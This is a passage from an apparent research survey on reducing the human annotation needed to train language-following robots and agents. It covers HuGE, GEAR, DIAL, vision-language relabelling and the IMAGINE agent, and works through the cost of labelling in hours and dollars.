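This separation is why HuGE tolerates mistaken comparisons. For example, a robot might have to reach the far side of a wall while people keep choosing a dead end because it is close to the goal in a straight line. If the distance were the reward, the robot would learn to stay in the dead end. Under HuGE, it wastes time exploring there, but it correctly learns how to reach the dead end. Once random movement takes it around the wall, it also has a recording of how to reach the goal. The policy uses that recording when someone later asks for the goal, and no human comparison can make it confuse the two places.

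Torne and colleagues tested this by adding heavy noise to simulated comparisons in a four-room building. The estimated distance then had three low points, only one of them at the goal. The robot learned to reach all three, so it still reached the goal on request, but it needed more practice. If the comparisons were pure noise, the robot would explore without direction. That might take impractically long in a large environment, but it would not teach the policy a wrong goal.

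The protection depends on a goal that the program can recognise without human judgement, such as a particular position or picture. Goyal and colleagues' Atari agent had similar protection because the game defined success. An instruction to put a cup near the speaker does not come with a target picture, so someone would have to choose one and thereby decide what "near" means. HuGE therefore reduces the human effort needed to reach a known goal, but does not learn whether behaviour fulfils an instruction.

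In the largest test with people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons for a simulated arm that had to open two cabinets and a microwave in a fixed order. Thirty comparisons took less than two minutes on average, so the whole set took about three hours in total. On physical robots, one annotator made about 130 comparisons while an arm learned to pick up and place objects, and 150 while it learned to draw the letter U. Both robots started from five demonstrations. The tests of HuGE against other methods used a program in place of human annotators.

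Asking people for labels less often reduced the number of labels but increased the amount of practice the agent needed. Torne and colleagues suggest asking less often in simulation, where practice is easy to get, and more often on a physical robot, where the amount of practice usually limits training.

HuGE also needs someone or something to return the robot to its starting position after each attempt. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) removed most of this work with a version called GEAR, in which the robot alternates between heading for the goal and returning to the start. Because the robot may be stuck, the program considers only situations that the robot can probably reach from where it is, based on earlier recordings.

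A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room over eight hours, using 453 comparisons from 40 Mechanical Turk workers. A robot arm learned to push an object between two corners in an hour, using 200 comparisons from 22 workers. The workers did not have to respond immediately because the robots kept practising while they waited. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations, and someone had to free the arm's object from a corner roughly every half hour.

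GEAR does not require experts to make the comparisons. In a simulated version of the navigation task, it learned about equally well from a crowd of non-experts, a group made up mostly of computer scientists and roboticists, a single non-expert and a single expert. The researchers screened the non-expert crowd, and 12 of the 78 workers did not meet the requirements. Four of each worker's 12 questions had known answers, so a third of the answers were used to check the workers instead of guiding the robot.

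Setting up the robots still took expertise. GEAR used positions computed from camera images, and Balsells and colleagues say computing them needed considerable tuning. They also warn that a robot exploring by itself can do something dangerous, and occasional comparisons give people no way to stop it.

### Spreading a few human descriptions over many recordings

Vision-language models trained on a few human examples can supply the sentences that a language-following system needs. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) started with 80,000 demonstrations by a kitchen robot, which operators had recorded from a list of 551 commands such as "pick apple". Crowd workers wrote two descriptions of each of 2,800 demonstrations after looking at its first and last images. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that measures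 how well a text matches an image, on these 5,600 sentences.

The method, called DIAL, uses CLIP to choose sentences for each episode from a pool of 18,719, which contains the crowd workers' descriptions and suggestions from the language model GPT-3. The researchers varied how many of the chosen sentences they kept, had people judge whether those sentences were accurate, and trained a robot by behavioural cloning on each version of the data. They then tested the robots on 60 instructions that did not appear in training.

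| Sentences kept | Number added | Accurate according to people | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 42.5% |
| Ten best for each episode | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Best one for each episode | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Those with at least 10% probability | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Those with at least 20% probability | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Those with at least 30% probability | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

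The best robot trained on almost seven added sentences for every human-written one, although nearly a third of the added ones were wrong. Adding 800,000 sentences, 43% of them wrong, gave a lower success rate than adding none. With 80 trials per robot, the small differences in the last column could be due to chance, but the gap between 35% and 60% is too large for that.

The human sentences were still needed alongside the added ones. Success fell from 60.0% to 36.7% when the researchers trained the robot on the operators' commands and CLIP's choices but left out the crowd workers' descriptions. The crowd workers and CLIP saw only the first and last image, so neither could describe how the robot had moved. DIAL sometimes failed when an instruction required a movement the robot had not learned.

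In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tried the idea in the Playhouse with even less human labelling. They started with an agent that had learned from human play how to lift things but had not learned the names of ten objects. It lifted arbitrary objects in about 10,000 episodes. A large version of Flamingo then answered the question "What is this object?" from the last image of each episode. A program turned each answer into an instruction such as "Lift a racket", and the agent trained on its own behaviour paired with these instructions.

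With no examples in the prompt, Flamingo's answer contained the object's official name in 54.7% of episodes, and the retrained agent lifted the right object 64.4% of the time. Adding 32 labelled example images raised the share of correct labels to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%. With perfect labels from the simulator, the agent succeeded 97.9% of the time.

The two sets of labels contained different kinds of error. Without examples in the prompt, Flamingo often gave a name that wasn't one of the ten, such as "ping pong paddle" for the racket. The agent was never asked to lift a ping pong paddle, so this label did little harm. With examples, Flamingo nearly always chose one of the ten names, even when it had to guess. If Flamingo labeled a car as a plane, the agent learned to lift cars when asked for planes. When the researchers dropped the half of the labels with the lowest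 confidence, the agent's success rate rose from 52.9% to 78.6% with examples. Without examples, it rose only to 66.1%, because Flamingo's confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

Nair and colleagues' filter for unclear episodes and DIAL's probability threshold both improved the robot's performance by leaving it with fewer but more reliable sentences. Konyushkova and colleagues' reward model tolerated many more wrong labels because they all marked successes as failures, which lowers the score of every success by a similar amount. Calling a car a plane, by contrast, gives the agent a wrong example to follow.

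Sumers and colleagues measured accuracy against the simulator's list of names, not against human labels. A person would probably accept "ping pong paddle", so Flamingo's agreement with people may have been higher than 54.7%. In another experiment, which sorted objects into food and toys, Flamingo often labeled the plastic-looking bananas and carrots as toys. Many people would do the same, but those labels were wrong for the researchers' purpose.

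Current models would probably recognise a racket more reliably than Flamingo and CLIP, which are old, but some labels depend on information that is not in the picture. The researchers invented a user, John Doe, who liked five of ten objects, and gave Flamingo a list of his likes and example images of every object. When he liked all the food and none of the toys, the retrained agent chose correctly 76.7% of the time. This fell to 64.2% when his tastes followed no pattern, while guessing would give 50%. A better model might use the list better, but John Doe or someone who knows him would still have to provide it.

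### Models that set the tasks and the scores

In these relabelling projects, people still chose what the agent would practise. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from late 2025, can automate that choice too. Once the agent has learned from people's recordings, Gemini proposes tasks in a new game world and scores the agent's attempts, so the agent can train on the results without a person rating each attempt.

An agent trained on a model's scores learns what people want only as far as those scores match human judgement, and how closely they match depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues' automatic judge nearly always matched human judgements of basic kitchen actions, but the best general-purpose models in the November 2026 benchmark failed to detect most losses of progress.

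Liang, Lin and colleagues, who ran that benchmark, point out that a model trained to give verdicts can reject only the kinds of failure covered by its negative examples, unless it understands the instruction well enough to recognise others. RoboReward uses artificial failures to try to widen that coverage without more human labels.

Zhang and colleagues describe the raw score from a general-purpose model without special training as a rough indication of meaning rather than a calibrated reward, so developers often have to rescale it or set a threshold. A small set of human verdicts could show where to set the threshold. For example, if most real successes score about 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 would reject them.

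Using one model to both set and score tasks may also hide mistakes. If the model confuses the upper drawer with the middle one, it may set the task of opening the middle drawer and then reward the agent for opening the upper one. The task and the score would agree, so a person would find the error only by checking both against the video.

### From labelling to auditing

The methods reduce different parts of the human work, and a wrong human label has different effects in each.

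| | Human labels | Saves mainly | Effect of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 images and 25 to 75 answers per task | Volume | Distorts the reward |
| Konyushkova and colleagues | 181 to 371 episodes per task, or 16 to 47 labelled step by step (all from a simulator) | Volume | Distorts the reward |
| Torne and colleagues | 130 to 2,678 comparisons per task | Volume and expertise | Slows exploration |
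| Balsells and colleagues | 200 to 453 comparisons per task | Expertise and supervision | Slows exploration |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,600 descriptions for all tasks | Volume | May spread to similar episodes |
| Sumers and colleagues | None, or about 30 example images | Volume | May spread to similar episodes |

For an agent that follows open-ended instructions, needing new labels for every task matters more than the number of labels each task needs. At Singh and colleagues' rate for the bookshelf task, 1,000 tasks would take 80,000 images of success and 75,000 answers. Only the methods that use vision-language models apply the same human labels to many different instructions, but people must then also measure how often the model is wrong.

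An audit of this kind need not grow with the amount of data. If people check n randomly chosen labels and find that a share a of them are correct, the statistical error of that share is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

Xiao and colleagues had people check CLIP's choices for 50 episodes. With one choice per episode and an accuracy of 69%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 6.5 percentage points. Checking 1,000 episodes would reduce it to 1.5 points, whether the model had labelled 40,000 episodes or four million. But checking more episodes would not correct for the checkers' own mistakes. If they are right 88% of the time, even a perfect model will seem wrong in 12% of cases.

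A random sample is also a poor way to find rare errors. An error that affects 1% of episodes has a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300, but an error that affects 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Training can make a rare error common if the model scores it highly. Auditors can find it sooner by checking the highest-scoring attempts first, as Singh and colleagues' system does when choosing what to ask people about, but they must repeat the check as the agent's behaviour changes.

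## What annotation costs, and whether people could replace a simulated describer

An auditor who needs ten seconds per label can check 1,000 of them in under three hours. Collecting the labels that train a reward model takes far longer. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters marked 364,690 five-minute Playhouse episodes, or about 30,400 hours of video. Each episode had an average of 1.2 raters, so the marking took about 36,500 hours if they watched everything at normal speed. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 20 years to do this.

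The table compares this dataset with others. A dash means that the figure can't be worked out from the published numbers.

| Labels | Number | Episodes or clips | People per episode | Hours of video | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for Atari clips (Goyal and colleagues) | 8,100 | 2,708 | 3 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Descriptions of a robot arm (Nair and colleagues) | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2 | – | – |
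| Descriptions of block pushing (Lynch and colleagues) | 299,000 | 299,000 | 1 | 488 | 2,100 |
| Playroom verdicts, per agent | 10,000 | 10,000 | Mostly 1 | Up to 170 | Up to 170 |
| Live Playhouse verdicts, per agent | 7,700 | 2,200 | 1 | 183 | 183 |
| STS verdicts, per agent | 1,600 | 1,600 | – | – | Up to 31 |
| Household verdicts for SuccessVQA (Du and colleagues) | At least 546,887 | 546,887 | 1 or more | – | 10,400 |
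| Playhouse progress marks | 5,104,000 | 364,690 | 1.2 | 30,400 | 36,500 |

Most of the person-hours are estimates. For the Atari clips, three workers each watched three seconds of video per clip, or seven hours in total, but writing the 8,100 sentences must have taken much longer. Lynch and colleagues' annotators picked 24 behaviours from each ten-minute video, so 299,000 labels would have required about 12,500 videos, or 2,100 hours of watching. The Playroom clips lasted at most a minute. For SuccessVQA, the estimate assumes each verdict took as long as one in the STS, which was at most 69 seconds.

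The figure of 36,500 hours for the progress marks could be too high, because raters could skip through a recording with the mouse, or too low, because placing marks takes time. Cao and colleagues' annotators needed 1.4 minutes per minute of robot video to mark intervals of poor work or lost progress. At that rate, the Playhouse marks would have taken 51,000 hours.

Playing the episodes that were later rated took at least another 30,400 person-hours, since every recording had at least one person in it, although some recordings may have come from the games DeepMind had already collected for imitation. Those games took 25,800 hours with two players each, or 51,700 person-hours. The marks and the demonstrations therefore took roughly similar amounts of human time.

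Evaluation takes less time, but it must be repeated for every new agent. At 183 hours per agent, live evaluation of the more than 500 agents in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* would have taken about 92,000 hours. The STS takes less than a sixth of that, or at most 15,300 hours.

Most of that saving probably comes from collecting fewer verdicts. Setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per live episode. If they judged every instruction, a live evaluation produced 7,700 verdicts at 86 seconds each. The STS produces 1,600 verdicts, which would take 69 seconds each if it used exactly a sixth of the human time. Judging a recording is therefore only a little faster than playing and judging, but fewer verdicts are enough to compare agents because the scenarios are fixed.

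### From hours to money

Hours are easier to compare than prices, because pay differs between countries and kinds of work. If annotators earned 20 dollars an hour, the Playhouse marks would cost about 730,000 dollars in wages, or 14 cents per mark. A live evaluation would cost about 3,700 dollars, and an STS evaluation at most 610 dollars.

These amounts cover only wages. A company that supplies annotators also charges for recruiting and supervising them, so its price per label is higher than the wage per label. The amounts also exclude researchers' time. For the STS, DeepMind's researchers had to choose the scenarios, and they report that it took significant engineering work to build and maintain the simulator's ability to restore a recorded situation exactly.

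Whether preparation or labelling takes more time depends on the size of the project. If a researcher spends two weeks (80 hours) writing guidelines and testing a labelling tool, that adds little to 36,500 hours of rating. For a robot that needs only 75 answers from a person, the same preparation would take far longer than the labelling.

### What IMAGINE asks of its describer

IMAGINE, the autotelic agent built by Colas and colleagues, acts in a much simpler world than the Playhouse, a flat square containing three objects. The agent can grasp the objects, and it can grow animals and plants by bringing them food or water. Before each episode, the agent tells the simulated describer which goal it has chosen, and the describer arranges the scene so that the goal is possible. If the goal is to grasp a red cat, the describer puts a red cat in the scene and fills the remaining places with random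 objects. After the episode, the describer looks at the final state and lists everything of interest that the agent has achieved.

In simulation, a program could still supply the objects the agent needs even if people took over the describing. With a physical robot, a person would have to bring those objects.

The describer uses a small grammar. It can form about 250 sentences that the agent could fulfil, but the researchers held back 64 of them to test the agent on sentences it had never heard. That leaves about 190. Several can be true at once. If the agent ends the episode holding a red chair, the describer says

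- you grasp red chair
- you grasp any chair
- you grasp red furniture
- you grasp any furniture
- you grasp any red thing

and adds any sentences about where the agent is, such as "you go top left". A blue cactus gives seven sentences instead of five, because it counts as both a plant and a living thing.

The example command in flowersteam's published *IMAGINE* code trains an agent for 167 rounds of 600 episodes, or 100,200 episodes. This fits the paper, in which 48,000 episodes is about halfway through training. At five sentences per episode, the describer produces roughly 500,000 sentences during a run.

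Annotation also has to be quick. A run takes about 36 hours, and an episode ends every 1.3 seconds on average. If a person needed ten seconds per sentence, 39 people would have to work at the same time, day and night, to keep up.

An experiment needs several runs because the result of each depends partly on chance. Colas and colleagues' study used 100 runs, ten for each of eight versions of the system and five for each of four others. If each run lasted 100,000 episodes, the describer commented on ten million episodes in total.

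### When the describer says less

The four versions with five runs apiece tested what happens when the describer says less. Colas and colleagues measured how well the agents carried out the 64 sentences that the describer never used, such as "grow any plant". An ordinary IMAGINE agent succeeds in 76% of attempts, partly because it imagines goals. Once it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", and practises that goal, using its own reward function to judge success. Agents that hear every description but do not imagine goals master only about half of the 64 sentences.

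| Describer | Sentences per run, roughly | Result on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a random 10% of episodes in full | 50,000 | About the same as full description without imagined goals |
| Describes the first 10% in full, then stops | 50,000 | Significantly better than full description without imagined goals |
| Gives one true and one false sentence after every episode | 200,000 | About the same as full description without imagined goals |
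| Gives one true and one false sentence after half of the episodes | 100,000 | About the same as full description without imagined goals |

The describer that stopped after the first 10% of episodes produced the strongest result with a tenth of the usual number of sentences. This is probably because the agent learns early what the sentences mean and can then practise with a good reward function for the remaining 90,000 episodes. Agents normally hear all the training sentences within the first few rounds, so later descriptions mainly add examples of sentences they already know. With only five runs per version, small differences could be due to chance.

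Chan and colleagues went further in a 3D world based on the video game Doom, where the agent had to walk to a named object, such as a green torch. Their simulated teacher gave descriptions only during the first 10% or the first 1% of training. Even when descriptions stopped after 1% of training, the agent learned about as well as with descriptions throughout, while an agent without any descriptions did not learn the task.

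The 1% result doesn't carry over directly to an agent like IMAGINE, because the game in the Doom experiment kept rewarding the agent for reaching the right object after the descriptions stopped. The descriptions only had to get learning started, by turning early failures into successes at other goals. IMAGINE has no such reward, so any misunderstanding that remains when the descriptions stop will persist. The Doom result also rests on only two training runs.

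### A budget for human describers

A simple formula estimates the human time needed for one run:

hours = episodes × share described × sentences per episode × seconds per sentence / 3,600.

The estimates below make these assumptions:

- The run lasts 100,200 episodes, and people write five sentences for each one they describe.
- Each sentence takes ten seconds. This is a guess. The volunteers who compared pairs of situations for Torne and colleagues took less than four seconds per comparison, and a contractor who drew reward sketches took between 36 and 58 seconds for each.
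- In the first column of results, people see at a glance what the agent has achieved, so watching takes no extra time. The second column adds five minutes of watching per episode, as in the Playhouse.
- In the last row, people write 50,000 sentences and the learned reward function then works alone. They check 300 of its judgements after every further 10,000 episodes, at ten seconds each plus any watching.

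| What people describe | Sentences | Hours without watching | Hours with five-minute episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 501,000 | 1,392 | 9,742 |
| 1% of episodes | 5,010 | 14 | 97 |
| The first 10,000 episodes, followed by checks | 50,000 | 146 | 1,205 |

Full description would take 100,200 × 1 × 5 × 10 / 3,600 = 1,392 hours, which is under 4% of the time that the Playhouse marks took. One person could do it in about nine months, for 27,800 dollars in wages at 20 dollars an hour. So people could supply as many sentences as the program does for a single IMAGINE run, provided that the simulation waited for them.

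The approach in the last row takes about a tenth as many hours as full description, and its 50,000 sentences are roughly what the simulated describer provided when it stopped after the first 10% of episodes. Doubling the number of episodes would add 1,392 hours to full description but only about eight hours of checks to the last row, as long as the reward function remained accurate.

Describing 1% would cost less than 300 dollars, but these experiments don't show whether that would be enough for IMAGINE, because the smallest share Colas and colleagues tested was 10%.

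The researchers could also pay people once, train a reward function on their descriptions, and use it in every later run, so that repeating the experiment would not multiply the cost. In one comparison by Colas and colleagues, agents given a reward function trained beforehand ended up doing about as well as agents that learned the function while practising. Reusing the function would make experiments affordable, but they would no longer test whether an agent can learn from a person as it goes along.

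The second column is more relevant to agents that act in richer worlds. In that column, watching takes six times as long as writing, so having people write fewer or shorter sentences would save little time. Shorter episodes would save much more, as would software that finds the few seconds in which something happened.

### People do not list everything that is true

The formula gives five sentences from a person the same weight as five from the program. But a person who sees the agent holding a red chair will probably write only "you picked up the red chair", and IMAGINE counts the other known sentences as false.

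The damage depends on how often the sentence is true. When IMAGINE trains its reward function, it picks examples so that 20% of those for each sentence are positive, however rare the sentence is. Suppose that a sentence is true in a share p of episodes, and that people mention it in a random share m of those. The wrong labels then make up a share p(1 − m) / (1 − pm) of the negative examples. If the network learns the proportion of positive labels, its output for a state in which the sentence is true is

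R = 0.2 / [0.2 + 0.8 × p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)].

IMAGINE gives a reward if the output is above 0.5. If a sentence is true in 2% of episodes and people mention it one time in five, R is 0.94, so the agent is still rewarded. If the sentence is true in 40% of episodes, R falls to 0.42, and the agent gets no reward when it succeeds. In general, the agent is still rewarded for a sentence that is true in fewer than a quarter of episodes, even if people often leave it out, but it may not be for a very common one, perhaps about the agent's position.

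This calculation assumes random omissions, but people's omissions follow a pattern. If nobody ever writes "you grasp any living thing", the sentence never enters the agent's list of known goals, and the agent never practises that more general goal unless it happens to imagine the sentence. The agent doesn't learn a wrong meaning for the sentence as a result.

The grammar is so small that a program could derive the other four sentences from "red chair", because someone has already written down that chairs are furniture. People would then need to write only one sentence per episode, and full description would take 278 hours instead of 1,392. This doesn't work for open-ended language, since no program can list everything that follows from "you put the cup near me".

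In the two versions of IMAGINE where the describer gave one true and one false sentence, the agent did not have to infer what an omission meant. A person could avoid the same problem by describing one achievement and then answering yes or no to another sentence, which would take two short responses per episode.

### Rare goals, late answers and tired describers

Describing a random 1% of episodes gives each of the 190 sentences about 26 descriptions on average, but the average hides large differences. An achievement that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would happen about 100 times in a run, and the expected number of descriptions is one. The chance that nobody ever describes it is

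0.999¹⁰⁰² = 37%.

With full description, the agent would almost certainly hear the sentence early, add it to its goals and practise it. A low share therefore slows the discoveries for which a describer is most useful. Describing the first 1% instead would be worse in this respect, because an untrained agent seldom does anything difficult. The agent has to bring food to an animal before anyone can tell it that it has made the animal grow.

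People could do better than a random sample by choosing what to describe. A person would probably remark on the first time the agent grows a lion, but not on the thousandth time it picks up a chair. The budget does not account for this kind of judgement. Sigaud and colleagues point out that good tutors keep adjusting their help to what a child can almost do alone, but they consider it too much to ask a tutor to monitor an agent's progress and keep supplying new tasks throughout a potentially endless course of learning.

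Late answers matter less in simulation. IMAGINE updates its reward function only once every 1,200 episodes, or every 26 minutes at its usual speed. If people describe 1% of episodes, one person can describe the 12 from each interval in ten minutes. Describing all 1,200 would take one person nearly 17 hours, so the simulation would have to pause or the agent would have to practise with an outdated reward function. A physical robot can also continue while it waits, as Balsells and colleagues' robots did.

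The ten-second estimate assumes a steady pace, but anyone writing short sentences about coloured shapes for nine months would become slower and less accurate. Splitting the work among many people would reduce fatigue but add variation in wording, which IMAGINE cannot handle well. It learns language from scratch, so a new agent treats "pick up the red chair" and "grasp red chair" as unrelated until it has encountered both many times. Colas and colleagues left out pretrained language models because they wanted to study an agent without prior knowledge. Adding a pretrained model would be an obvious first change for an agent with human describers.

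### How far the budget extends to richer worlds

IMAGINE can learn from so few sentences partly because its designers gave the agent a list of every object's type, colour, size and position rather than images, and built a reward function that examines each object separately with the same small network. Colas and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two reward functions on the same 50,000 described episodes. They measured the F₁ score, which is high only if the function finds most of the successes and most of the successes it reports are real.

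| Reward function | F₁ on sentences from training | F₁ on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Examines each object separately | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Receives all objects as one list | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The second function learned from the same descriptions but was too inaccurate to train an agent. Therefore, 50,000 sentences may be more than enough for one design and far too few for another, and an agent that has to recognise objects in camera images would presumably need more.

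The gap between the two columns matters once people stop providing descriptions. Even the better function is much less reliable on sentences it wasn't trained on. These are the sentences an autotelic agent imagines for itself, so human checks should concentrate on them.

The number of different sentences also affects the annotation budget. In the version where the describer stopped after 10% of the episodes, the agent received each of its 190 sentences about 260 times on average. Lynch and colleagues' annotators wrote 87,000 different sentences, and 260 descriptions of each would take about 63,000 hours at ten seconds apiece. This estimate is too pessimistic, because their robot carried out most of its commands after training on an average of 3.4 clips per sentence. However, it learned by imitating skilled operators and did not have to discover the behaviour itself.

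As an agent improves, people also have to annotate its new behaviour, because a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it was trained on. DeepMind's two rounds of tower building had 121,000 episodes in total. If every episode lasted five minutes, that is 10,100 hours of video. With one person playing and one rating at normal speed, the two rounds would have taken about 20,000 person-hours for a single kind of task. A full human description of an IMAGINE run, which covers about 190 different goals, would take a fourteenth of that time.

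### Agents that have learned from living people

The parts of a human-taught autotelic agent exist in different systems. IMAGINE chooses its own goals but learns from a program. DeepMind's Playhouse agent and Balsells and colleagues' robots learned from people but pursued goals set by others.

Sigaud and colleagues argue that autotelic agents still have to become teachable by ordinary people. They warn that people without training tend to teach in ways that do not fit the assumptions of reinforcement learning. In their checklist, IMAGINE has only preliminary language learning and cannot model its tutor or recognise when someone is trying to teach it. An agent that took every human sentence as a complete and literal report would misread much of what people said to it.

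A first experiment with people could be inexpensive. Researchers could keep IMAGINE's small world, let the simulator arrange the scenes, and ask people to describe each of the first 10,000 episodes in a sentence of their own and answer one yes-or-no question about it. At ten seconds for each sentence and each answer, that would take 56 hours. Researchers could use the simulator to check which sentences are true, count every omission and mistake, and measure how much each kind reduces what the agent learns.
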